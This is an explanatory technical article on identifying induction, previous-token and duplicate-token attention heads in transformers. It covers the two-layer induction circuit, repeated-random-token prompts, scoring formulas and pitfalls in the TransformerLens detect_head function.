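# Synthetic prompts for identifying induction, previous-token and duplicate-token attention heads

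## What are induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads?

Induction heads, previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads are three kinds of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, that move information from one place in a text to another. These three kinds form during training, and they are among the few parts of a language model whose workings researchers can explain step by step. Researchers usually find them by giving the model an artificial prompt, such as a block of random tokens that appears twice in a row, and measuring where each head attends.

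### Tokens, heads and the attention pattern

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and at each position it predicts the next token. The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. In the simplest designs, this vector begins as a code for the token plus a code for its place in the sequence. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers can read whatever an early layer writes at a position, unless some layer removes it. Only attention heads carry information between positions, because the other main components of a layer work on one position at a time.

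At each position, a head takes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions. The weights make up its attention pattern, a table with one row per reading position (the query) and one column per position read from (the key). A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token, so every entry for a later position is zero. The table is therefore lower-triangular, with one usable entry in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Each row sums to 1.

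The weights come from a comparison of vectors. The head computes a query vector at the reading position i and a key vector at each candidate position j, and their dot product (suitably scaled) gives a score s(i, j). A function called softmax then turns the scores in a row into weights:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / sum of exp(s(i, l)) over all positions l up to i

A moderate lead in the scores is enough to give one position almost all of a row's attention. If a row has seven candidate positions with equal scores, each gets one seventh of the attention. If one score exceeds the other six by 5, that position gets about 96%.

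Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's weights separate into two circuits. The QK (query-key) circuit determines the attention pattern, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a given position. Two heads can therefore share an attention pattern but have opposite effects, and the pattern alone can't distinguish them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two such groups of heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. Both groups attend to a person's name in the same way, but one raises the probability that the name comes next and the other lowers it.

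Because each row sums to 1, a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. In many models, it attends to the start token, a special token that comes first in the input. According to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head with no match attends there and does nothing. The value vector at such a position (the information the head would pick up from it) is small, so the head writes very little.

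In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of sentences from Wikipedia, and for some heads the figure was over 97%. They called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. More than half of the attention in its middle layers went to the separator tokens that mark where a text ends, and small changes to that attention barely affected the model's output. Researchers now often call such a position an attention sink. A high weight on it usually means that the head has no relevant token to attend to at that point in the text.

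### Three targets in one sequence

The three head types differ in which earlier position they attend to. The repeated sequence "a b c d a b c d", with a start token in front, distinguishes them. The table shows which position each type attends to from the second "b".

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | b | c | d | a | b | c | d |
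| Role for the second "b" | resting place | | duplicate | induction target | | previous token | reading position | hidden | hidden |

A previous-token head attends to the position immediately before the current one, here the second "a" at position 5. A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, here the first "b" at position 2. An induction head attends to the token that followed that earlier occurrence, here the first "c" at position 3. It also raises the probability of "c", the correct next token in this sequence.

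The induction target is always the token right after the duplicate, so the two are easy to confuse in a picture of an attention pattern. A head that copied the duplicate would predict "b" after "b", while a head that copies the induction target continues the sequence. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads are defined only by where they attend, which the QK circuit determines. The definition of an induction head also includes a condition on the OV circuit, which an attention pattern cannot confirm.

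During the first "a b c d", no token has yet occurred twice, so duplicate-token and induction heads have no earlier match to attend to and put most of their attention on the start token. A previous-token head has a target at almost every position.

The role of duplicate-token heads is easiest to see in a task Wang and colleagues studied, where GPT-2 small must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal about its position. Later heads use this signal to steer the prediction away from "John" and so towards "Mary".

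### How two heads perform induction

A single head can find a duplicate because both occurrences of "b" have the same token code, so the QK circuit only has to match identical codes. A previous-token head can use the position codes. Induction is harder because, at the second "b", the model needs to find the first "c", whose original code doesn't record that a "b" came before it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the two positions "initially have no shared information". Distance doesn't generally help either, since the target may be three positions back or three hundred.

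The solution takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head reading at the first "c" attends to the "b" before it. Its OV circuit writes a code for "b" into the residual stream at that position, which now holds "c" together with a record that "b" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "b" from the token "b". It computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head left behind. The key at the first "c" matches, so that position gets a high score and most of the attention.
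3. The OV circuit of the induction head reads "c" from that position and raises the probability of "c" as the next token.

The second step works because the keys have in effect moved one position along, so a search for "b" ends at the token after "b". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head feeds into the keys of another. The previous-token head wrote its record when the model first processed "c", before any token had repeated. It writes one at every position, whether or not a later token uses it.

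Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a version of the claim that one layer cannot perform induction. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of length m and p bits of numerical precision can solve the task on inputs of n tokens only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and its precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

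The proof uses the model to build a messaging scheme. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. They form a sequence by placing one of Bob's markers before each of Alice's bits. The marker is a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that performs induction must output the wanted bit at that final position. In a one-layer model, each head computes a ratio of sums there, and each sum splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that Bob can work out himself. Alice could therefore send only her parts, which take roughly h × m × p bits, and Bob could finish the calculation. Any such scheme needs at least k bits, so h × m × p cannot be much smaller than k. The theorem does not rule out a one-layer model that performs induction if the model is very large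 or handles only short inputs.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) supports this with experiments. Induction heads never formed in the standard one-layer models. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key became a trainable mix of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier, which builds in what a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. With that change, one-layer models also became much better at predicting tokens late in a text than tokens near its start, an improvement that had previously required at least two layers.

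Muşat and colleagues studied the weights of a small two-layer model, with one head per layer, which they trained to recall which label had followed which item. The first layer learned to attend to the previous position, and the second to the token whose predecessor matched the query. In a simplified version of the model, training could change only 19 numbers that mattered. Only three became large, one for each of the steps above. When they allowed only those three to change, the induction head still emerged, if anything slightly sooner.

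The circuit is more complicated in larger models. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the induction heads at first appeared to depend on a single previous-token head. After correcting a bug in their software, Elhage and colleagues found that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. They also mention a second possible route to induction, which uses position codes. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found the two-step circuit with more than one head at each step. They traced two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9, counting from zero), back through their keys to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

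### Where the names come from

Researchers noticed some of these patterns before they could explain them. In 2019 several groups ran ordinary text through trained models and described what the heads attended to. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half their attention on the previous token. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which studied translation models, called a head "positional" if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the token just before or just after. Vig and Belinkov found that head 4.11 of GPT-2 small attends to the previous token, three years before Wang and colleagues identified the same head by a different method. Vig and Belinkov also described a head, 5.1, that concentrates on words in repeated phrases, often far apart. It looks like a good candidate for an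 induction head, a concept that didn't exist yet.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models and named them by analogy with inductive reasoning, because the heads predict that if B followed A once, it will follow A again. Olsson and colleagues then defined induction heads more strictly, by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, before Wang and colleagues introduced the name "duplicate token heads" in 2022. Researchers still disagree about whether induction heads should be defined by their behaviour or by the underlying circuit.

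Attention patterns on natural text can be misleading, as head 4.11 shows. Vig and Belinkov also scored each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by how much of its attention links words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Head 4.11 scored highest, at 42%, yet its attention varied least with the content of the text. Neighbouring tokens in their corpus have a 42% chance of standing in such a relation, so a head that only attends one token back can appear to track grammar. Ordinary language is full of such coincidences. Large models today also have thousands of heads, far more than GPT-2 small, so researchers need a way to test every head for each of the three functions without letting the regularities of language decide the result.

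## Why test heads on repeated random tokens, and how is the prompt built?

Researchers usually remove language from the input by repeating a block of random tokens, so no grammar or meaning helps the model predict the first copy. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that the model can predict the second copy by retrieving the token that followed the current one in the first. Repetition is almost the only usable clue in the second copy, so a head whose attention follows the repeat is probably responding to the repeat itself.

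Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for a software library that exposes a model's internals, shows how much repetition can improve prediction. The tutorial gives Google's Gemma 7B a sequence of 20 random digits, followed by the same sequence again. The model's accuracy was about 5–10% in the first copy, roughly the same as random guessing, and rose to about 80–100% after the first four digits of the second copy.

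*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* ties this ability to induction. Researchers trained models with a method that suppresses inductive copying, then gave them 1,000 random sequences, each followed by a copy missing only its last token, which the models had to supply. Their accuracy was 66% lower than that of an ordinarily trained model, and 89% lower under a harsher version of the method.

Random tokens also help separate induction from a simpler strategy. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head that attends from the second "cat" to "sat" may be performing induction, or it may attend to any earlier word that could plausibly come next, such as a verb after a noun, even if that word didn't follow "cat" before. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads on random sequences to rule out heads that merely pick plausible words. In a random block, the token after "copper" is usually no more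 plausible as a next word than any other, so a preference for plausible words doesn't favour the induction target. Some blocks will contain a natural pair such as "New" and "York" by chance, but averaging over several blocks means this has little effect on the score.

Repeated random tokens are unlike almost anything in the training data, so a head might behave unusually on them. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, checked this in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on speech and text. They scored its heads on random sequences and on well-formed prompts with worked examples, and the scores were distributed similarly across heads. Li and colleagues see the unusual input as an advantage, because it prevents the normal statistics of language from affecting the result.

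### Building the prompt

The construction takes five steps:

1. Choose a pool of tokens, leaving out special tokens and usually the most and least common ones.
2. Draw n tokens from the pool at random. These form the block.
3. Add one or more exact copies of the block.
4. Put the start token in front.
5. Run the model, record every head's attention pattern, and repeat with fresh blocks.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used the prompt to study pieces of a model's weight matrices rather than attention patterns, but they built it in the same way. The recipes differ in most details:

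| Work | Tokens in the block | Block length | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | random, without the most and least common | 25 | 4 |
| Pouw and colleagues | random and all different, without the top and bottom 4% by frequency | 50 | 4 |
| Cao and colleagues | random, from the interior of the vocabulary | 60 | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | the 100 most common English tokens with a leading space, in random order | 100 | 2 |
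| Penzai | random digits | 20 | 2 |

One reason to drop the rarest tokens is that a model may have learned very little about them. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) supports this with a theoretical analysis of a two-layer transformer, in which the induction mechanism does not activate if the input contains tokens from outside the training distribution. A working induction head could therefore fail the test just because the prompt contains rare tokens. There is less reason to drop the most common tokens. Words such as "the" and punctuation marks can follow almost anything, and some heads treat them specially, but Li and colleagues built their whole prompt from common tokens and still found clear induction heads.

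The right token pool depends on the model. The Penzai tutorial uses digits because token IDs drawn uniformly from Gemma's vocabulary tend to confuse the model. The problem is more severe in Chronos, a model that forecasts time series by turning each value into a token. Chronos scales its inputs so that nearly all fall between token IDs 1910 and 2187. Blocks sampled from the whole vocabulary therefore consist mostly of tokens that rarely appear in its inputs, and induction heads show up much more clearly when tokens are sampled only from that range.

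### Where the three targets lie

Let the start token be at position 0. The i-th token of the block is then at position i in the first copy and at position n + i in the second. For a head reading at position n + i, the targets are:

- **previous token:** n + i − 1
- **duplicate token:** i
- **induction:** i + 1

The duplicate-token target is position i, where the same token appeared in the first copy, and the induction target is i + 1, the position of the token that followed it. In the example "a b c d a b c d", the block length is 4 and the second "b" has i = 2, so the formulas give position 5 for the previous token, 2 for the duplicate and 3 for the induction target, as in the table. For the last token of the block (i = n), the induction target is n + 1, the first token of the second copy, because it immediately follows the end of the first copy.

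The three positions differ whenever n is at least 3, so a single run of the model can test for all three functions. (With n = 2, the induction target is also the previous token.) The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction targets are always 1, n and n − 1 positions back, so each function appears in the attention pattern as a stripe parallel to the main diagonal. Li and colleagues found such a stripe in head 5.1 of GPT-2 small, the head that Vig and Belinkov had noticed on repeated phrases. During the first copy, the head attends mostly to the start token, as expected.

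These indices are easy to get wrong by one. Six months after publication, Olsson and colleagues corrected their definition of prefix matching, their term for attention to the induction target. Their description of how to compute the score still refers to tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Read literally, that is position i − 1, but their definition requires i + 1.

### Faults in the prompt and how to control for them

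Leaving out the start token can cause a test to miss real induction heads. Olsson and colleagues included one in their prefix-matching prompt but mistakenly left it out of their separate copying test. They report that without it, some heads that did prefix matching on real data would get "anomalously low scores" on the test sequences. This is probably because these heads attend to the start token by default and, without it, have to use an ordinary token instead.

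A very large number of heads can rest their attention on the first token. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, classified heads by the target each attends to most strongly, and required at least 30 times the attention that target would get if attention were spread evenly. In Pythia 410M and the models with about a billion active parameters, at least 70% of heads fell into the first-token class.

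A token can repeat by chance within a block, which creates an extra target, but this is rare with a large vocabulary. A block of 50 tokens contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each pair has a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.02. Drawing tokens without replacement, as Pouw and colleagues did, prevents these repeats entirely.

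A token that repeats by chance can split an induction head's attention between two targets, and a test that counts only one of them would understate the head's induction. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a blog post about a small two-layer model, shows this split. Its prompts have 13 positions and contain "A B", later "A C", and a final "A", with random tokens elsewhere. The induction head attended to both "B" and "C" from the final "A". The model gave "B" and "C" roughly equal probability when both were far back, and favoured "C" when the second "A" was within four positions of the end.

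Small pools make repeats unavoidable. The 20 digits in the Penzai prompt contain 17 pairs of matching digits, and even two digits in a row don't always identify the right place, since "97" is followed by 6 at one point and by 5 at another. Any three neighbouring digits occur only once in the block, which may partly explain why Gemma needed about four digits before its predictions became accurate.

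Heavier repetition changes the task. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading language models copy random strings almost perfectly but often overrun or stop early on long runs of one letter. A short stretch of context identifies a single earlier place in a random string but not in a long run of identical letters, so there a model has to keep track of position instead.

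A more serious fault is the fixed block length. The induction target is always n − 1 positions back, so a head that always attended 24 positions back would get a perfect induction score on blocks of 25 tokens. Such a head is unlikely in a model trained on ordinary text, where repeats occur at all distances, but heads with short offsets do exist. The Penzai tutorial found one in Gemma that attends two tokens back, and it would look exactly like an induction head on blocks of three tokens.

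The risk is greater for small models trained on synthetic repeats. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that the variety of distances in the training data influences whether a model learns a shortcut or an induction head. A model trained on only one distance can predict the repeats with little content matching.

The simplest control is to use several block lengths. A head that always attends 24 positions back scores perfectly at n = 25 and close to zero at n = 26, while an induction head should score about the same on both. Another is to put two copies of the block at random places in a longer sequence of random tokens, so that the distance between them changes from prompt to prompt.

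*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes a more direct test of the two explanations. It compares a head's attention to a position that has the right preceding tokens but is in the wrong place with its attention to one that is in the right place but has the wrong preceding tokens. A head that matches content attends more to the first.

Converting the random tokens to text and back can also break the repeat. If the block begins with "put" and ends with "in", the text reads "input" where the copies meet, and a tokeniser may turn that into a single token. Every later token is then one position too early for the formulas. Reading position n + i now holds the token numbered i + 1 in the block. The supposed induction target, position i + 1, holds the same token, so a duplicate-token head would pass as an induction head.

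If the tokenizer merges tokens inside the block, it does so in both copies, so the block still repeats but is shorter than n. Giving the model token IDs directly is safest. If the prompt has to be text, Li and colleagues' words with leading spaces and Penzai's digits both avoid merges, since each word or digit remains a separate token. It also helps to check that the tokens at positions i and n + i match for every i.

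### More copies, or a single repeated pair

With four copies, three quarters of the random tokens have an earlier match, compared with half with two copies. But a token in the fourth copy has three earlier occurrences, so it has three induction targets, which are n − 1, 2n − 1 and 3n − 1 positions back.

Heads differ in how they divide their attention among such targets. Saanum (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and found varied attention patterns among the induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A test that counts only the most recent target would therefore score some heads too low. In Chronos, extra copies reduced the number of heads classified as induction heads, while longer blocks increased it. Two copies of a long block are better for seeing exactly where a head attends.

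Xu used a different arrangement, "filler A B filler A", in 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. A and B are random tokens with IDs from 100 to just under 10,000. The reading position is the final "A", the duplicate is the first "A", the induction target is "B", and the previous token is the last token of the filler. The distance between the two A's is easy to vary by changing the length of the filler, but each sequence provides only one reading position for induction, compared with n in a two-copy prompt.

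It is also a much harder test for the model. Without ablation, performance on these sequences was 4.05% for Pythia 1B, 1.00% for OLMo 1B and 4.80% for OLMoE. A single repeated token is weak evidence that a longer passage is about to repeat, whereas in a repeated block the evidence grows with every token. Induction heads that match several preceding tokens also have only one token to match here.

### Shuffling the second copy

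Cao and colleagues used two prompts, each with a block of 60 tokens followed by a second copy. They kept the copy in order in one prompt to identify induction, and shuffled it in the other to identify duplicate detection. Every token in the shuffled copy has occurred before, but at no fixed distance.

Suppose the j-th token of the shuffled half was at position p in the first half. The table shows where idealised heads would attend on each prompt.

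| Head | Ordered copy, reading at n + i | Shuffled copy, reading at n + j |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | n + i − 1 | n + j − 1 |
| Duplicate-token | i | p |
| Induction, matches one token | i + 1 | p + 1 |
| Induction, needs several tokens to match | i + 1 | usually no full match |
| Always n − 1 positions back | i + 1 | j + 1 |

A simple induction head still operates after shuffling, but its prediction is almost always wrong. When n tokens are shuffled at random, the expected number of neighbouring pairs that stay adjacent in the same order is (n − 1)/n, or about one per prompt. A test of next-token prediction alone would therefore suggest that induction had disappeared, although the attention pattern would still show it.

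The shuffled copy is a good control for the fixed-distance fault. A head that always attends n − 1 positions back reaches the induction target only where a token has kept its place in the block (p = j). On average, exactly one token does, whatever the block length. With 60 tokens, the fixed-distance head's average hit rate falls from 100% to under 2%, while a one-token induction head still attends to the target.

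Real induction heads probably fall between the two induction rows of the table. Saanum found that they generally use the context before the matched token to choose between possible successors. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention in small two-layer models with a rule that matched one token and otherwise attended to the first position. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head, and a rule that also matched pairs of tokens recovered a further 10%. A head that uses earlier context should attend less strongly to p + 1 on a shuffled copy, so a lower score there does not by itself show that the head relies on distance.

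Cao and colleagues split weight matrices into components and scored each one by how much more strongly it contributed in the second half of the prompt than in the first, rather than measuring attention. The ordered prompt cannot isolate induction on this measure, because a component that detects duplicates would also respond throughout the second half. The shuffled prompt cannot isolate duplicate detection either, because an induction component that matches single tokens could still respond there. A component that simply responds more at later positions would score on both prompts, but could be identified by testing it on a sequence of 2n random tokens with no repeats.

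Another version of the prompt uses people's names. It lists 12 first names and then draws 120 more from the same 12, so each name recurs ten times on average. This checks whether a component that detects repeated random tokens also detects repeated names, as the task with Mary and John requires. Wang and colleagues had classed head 3.0 of GPT-2 small as a duplicate-token head, and one of its components ranked first on the shuffled tokens and second on the names.

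### Blocks of speech tokens

Pouw and colleagues adapted the repeated block to SpiritLM's two kinds of token. They used blocks of 50 text tokens, 50 speech tokens (each representing about 25 milliseconds of audio), or a mix of 25 of each. Prefix-matching heads were distributed similarly for all three, although their scores varied in strength.

On well-formed prompts, however, only 25 of the 50 heads that scored highest on speech tokens were also among the top 50 for text. Removing just the other 25 damaged SpiritLM's ability to learn a text-to-speech task from examples about as much as removing all 50. Ranking the heads on text alone could therefore miss heads that matter for speech.

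## How is a head's score computed?

Once the model has read a repeated random block, each head's attention score is the mean of one diagonal stripe of its attention pattern. As before, the start token is at position 0, the two copies of the block fill positions 1 to 2n, and A(i, j) is the weight the head gives to position j when it reads at position i. The three scores are:

- **previous-token score:** the mean of A(i, i − 1) over i = 1 to 2n
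- **duplicate-token score:** the mean of A(n + i, i) over i = 1 to n
- **induction score:** the mean of A(n + i, i + 1) over i = 1 to n

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. An induction score of 0.6 means that, on average, 60% of the head's attention in the second copy goes to the induction target. A head that puts 60% of its attention on the target at every position gets the same score as one that puts all of its attention there at six positions in ten and none at the rest.

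Researchers average the result over several random blocks. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) used 16 blocks of 128 tokens and also computed a "self" score, the mean of A(i, i), which measures attention to the current position. *HeadMem* (2026), which studies heads that retrieve relevant parts of a text, used eight blocks of 200 tokens and compared the induction score with the duplicate-token score. In Llama and Mistral models, the retrieval heads as a group attended to the token after a match, but in Qwen2.5 they attended to the matching token. The two scores come from neighbouring diagonals of A, so mixing them up would have reversed this finding.

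The formula in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) leaves out the end of the stripe, where the last token of the second copy has the first token of that copy as its induction target. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, this omission changes the score by at most 0.001.

A standard function for extracting a diagonal can cause a larger error on short blocks, because it also returns entries from the first copy. In "a b c d a b c d" with a start token, the full induction diagonal has six entries, and only four belong to the second copy. The other two are the attention from the first "c" to the start token and from the first "d" to the first "a". A perfect induction head that attends to the start token throughout the first copy has weights of 1 and 0 at these entries, so its mean is 5/6 instead of 1. With blocks of 50 tokens, the mean would be 51/52.

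Plotting the neighbouring diagonals as well is a good check for indexing errors. Li and colleagues averaged each head's scores before softmax, s(n + i, i + lag), for lags from −5 to 5. Lag 0 is the duplicate token and lag 1 is the induction target, so an induction head should peak at lag 1. If every known induction head in a model seems to peak at 0 or 2, the indices are probably wrong.

### The copying score

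None of these three scores depends on the head's output, so identifying an induction head also requires testing whether it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The copying score of Olsson and colleagues uses logits, the raw numbers that a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before softmax turns them into probabilities. They computed it in six steps and averaged the result over ten examples:

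1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, with no repeat, and take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
2. Multiply it by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on the logit of every token.
3. Subtract the mean effect. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences matter.
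4. Set all negative values to zero, which leaves only the tokens that the head promotes.
5. Divide the value for the attended token by the total for all tokens in the sample.
6. Rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "a", "b", "c" and "d". The head attends to "c" and changes the four logits by −1, 4, 8 and −3. The mean is 2, so step 3 gives −3, 2, 6 and −5, and step 4 gives 0, 2, 6 and 0. The share for "c" is 6/8, or 75%, which becomes 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

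The published description is not quite enough to reproduce the score. Olsson and colleagues write that the ratio in step 5 ranges from 0 to 0.5, but the ratio is a share of a total, which can reach 1. The limit would be 0.5 if the attended token counted twice in the denominator. The ratio in the example would then be 6/14, and the final score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

The neutral point of this scale is also below zero. A head that promotes all 25 tokens equally gives the attended token a 4% share, which becomes −0.92 if rescaled directly. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which they called "anti-copying" heads. Under the published formula, a negative score means that a head doesn't mainly promote the token it attends to, but the head doesn't necessarily suppress that token. Either way, an "anti-copying"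 head is not an induction head, though it would have been counted as one on its prefix-matching score alone.

Other papers measure copying differently:

- Li and colleagues use a measure from Elhage and colleagues that needs no prompt. They multiply the head's OV circuit by the model's embedding and unembedding, which gives a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every other token. The score is the sum of the table's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain directions, and positive ones here mean that tokens tend to promote themselves. This score also runs from −1 to 1, so it is easy to mistake for the score above. Olsson and colleagues found that the two correlate well in small models that have only attention layers.
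- *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the head's effect on a token's logit with its effects on 512 random tokens that do not appear in the sequence. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above their mean. Zero is neutral here, and there is no upper limit.
- *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) keeps the centring and the positive part, but measures the effect on the token that induction predicts, whether or not the head attends to it. It also reports that token's average rank.

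### How detect_head works

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, has a function called detect_head that scores every head in a model for any of the three types. The user supplies a text and the name of a head type. The version of 17 April 2026, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), first builds a target table with the same shape as the attention pattern:

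- **Previous-token table:** a 1 immediately to the left of the main diagonal in every row, and 0 elsewhere.
- **Duplicate-token table:** a 1 wherever the token at the reading position also occurs at an earlier position.
- **Induction table:** the duplicate-token table, shifted one column to the right.

For "a b c d a b c d" with a start token, the duplicate-token table has ones at (5, 1), (6, 2), (7, 3) and (8, 4). After the shift, the induction table has them at (5, 2), (6, 3), (7, 4) and (8, 5). The function finds matches by comparing tokens, so it does not need the block length. It counts tokens that repeat by chance as valid targets. If the tokeniser merges two tokens where the copies meet, the targets are still correct.

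The function then compares the table with each head's attention pattern in one of two ways. The default, "mul", multiplies the two entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the head's total attention, so the score is the fraction of the head's attention that lands on targets. The alternative, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between corresponding entries, divides by the number of rows and subtracts the result from 1. This score ranges from −1 to 1.

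TransformerLens' documentation page *transformer_lens.head_detector module* recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise tests. With "abs", a user can enter a predicted attention split in a table, such as 20 to 80 between two positions, and the score improves as the head's real split gets closer to the prediction. "Mul" gives the same score for any split between the two positions.

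### A perfect head that scores 4/9

If an induction head gives all its attention to the induction target in the second copy and to the start token everywhere else, its induction score is 1.0. This score is the mean over the four positions of the second copy. By default, detect_head gives the same head 4/9, or about 0.44, because the attention pattern has nine rows, each summing to 1, and only four of them contain a target. The other five rows lower the score even though the head has nothing to match there.

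On a two-copy prompt, the highest possible default score is n/(2n + 1), which is always below 0.5. The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' matching score, which uses the "mul" formula. They write that an ideal head scores 1, but their prompt has a start token and two copies of 100 words. If the sums run over the whole prompt, as in their formula, a perfect head can reach only 100/201.

The option `exclude_bos` fixes this by removing all attention to the start token before computing the score. The five resting rows then contribute nothing, so the perfect head scores 4/4, or 1.0, again. This option also has a drawback, which the table illustrates with two other heads. The weak induction head gives the target 10% of its attention in the second copy and gives all its other attention to the start token. The resting head attends only to the start token.

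| Measure | Perfect induction head | Weak induction head | Resting head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the diagonal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "mul" (default) | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| "mul", start token excluded | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined (0/0) |
| "abs" | 0.44 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| "abs", start token excluded | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With the start token excluded, "mul" cannot distinguish the weak head from the perfect one, because it measures only how the head divides its remaining attention. A real head always has a little attention left, so even one that attends almost entirely to the start token can get a high score. "Abs" gives the resting head 0.56, although that head never attends to a target, because excluding the start token removes most of its errors. The diagonal mean over the second copy avoids both problems.

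TransformerLens also has a bug that appears when the user passes a list of texts together with the name of a head type. It scores each text separately and averages the results, but silently ignores `exclude_bos`, the choice of "abs" and any restriction to particular heads. A user who averages over ten random blocks with the start token excluded will therefore get about 0.5 for a perfect induction head instead of 1.0. The February 2025 version has the same bug, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* (2025). Calling the function once for each text and averaging the scores afterwards avoids it.

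Reusing saved activations can cause another error. With "mul", the exclusion modifies the stored attention pattern in place, setting the start-token column to zero. If a user then calls the function again on the same activations with default settings, that column is still zero, and the perfect head in the example gets 1.0 instead of 4/9.

The function may soon have to change because it takes a HookedTransformer model, and TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove that class. The version 3.0 announcement (TransformerLens, 2026) says that existing code still runs through a compatibility layer for now. The diagonal means take only a few lines of code to compute and work with any library that returns attention patterns.

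### Four copies and the choice between sum and average

With more than two copies, the formula has to combine a head's attention to several induction targets. Pouw and colleagues sum a head's attention to all valid targets at each reading position, then average these sums over the 150 tokens in the second, third and fourth copies. Olsson and colleagues also use four copies, but their methods text describes averaging all the relevant entries in the attention pattern.

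Suppose a head divides its attention evenly among the valid targets. A token in the second copy has one target, which gets all the attention. A token in the third copy has two targets, which get half each, and a token in the fourth has three, which get a third each. The attention on targets sums to 1 at each of the 3n positions after the first copy, so Pouw and colleagues' formula gives 1.0. The average of entries divides the total attention, 3n, by the number of target entries, n + 2n + 3n = 6n, and gives 0.5.

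Any head that gives all its attention to valid targets scores 3n/6n, whether it splits that attention evenly or attends only to the most recent target. With r copies, the highest possible average is 2/r. The table compares the rules for four copies of a 25-token block, with heads that attend to the start token during the first copy.

| Rule | Head that splits evenly | Head that uses the most recent target |
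|---|---|---|
| Sum over targets, then average over tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all target entries | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most recent target only | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| detect_head, default | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| detect_head, start token excluded | 1.00 | 1.00 |

It is unclear whether Olsson and colleagues summed or averaged attention entries to compute their published scores. The caption to their results describes the average fraction of attention that a head gives to the expected token, which fits a sum better. The same perfect head would score 1.0 with a sum and 0.5 with an average.

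### Conflicting definitions of prefix matching

Papers also disagree about which position the score should measure, and some of the confusion goes back to Olsson and colleagues. Their text points to three different targets. For the second "b" in "a b c d a b c d", they are:

- **The first "c".** Their definition says that the head attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next". This is the induction target.
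- **The first "a".** This is the literal meaning of the off-by-one wording in their methods text.
- **The first "b".** Elsewhere in the methods, they explain that an induction head "attends to previous instances of the present token". This is the duplicate target.

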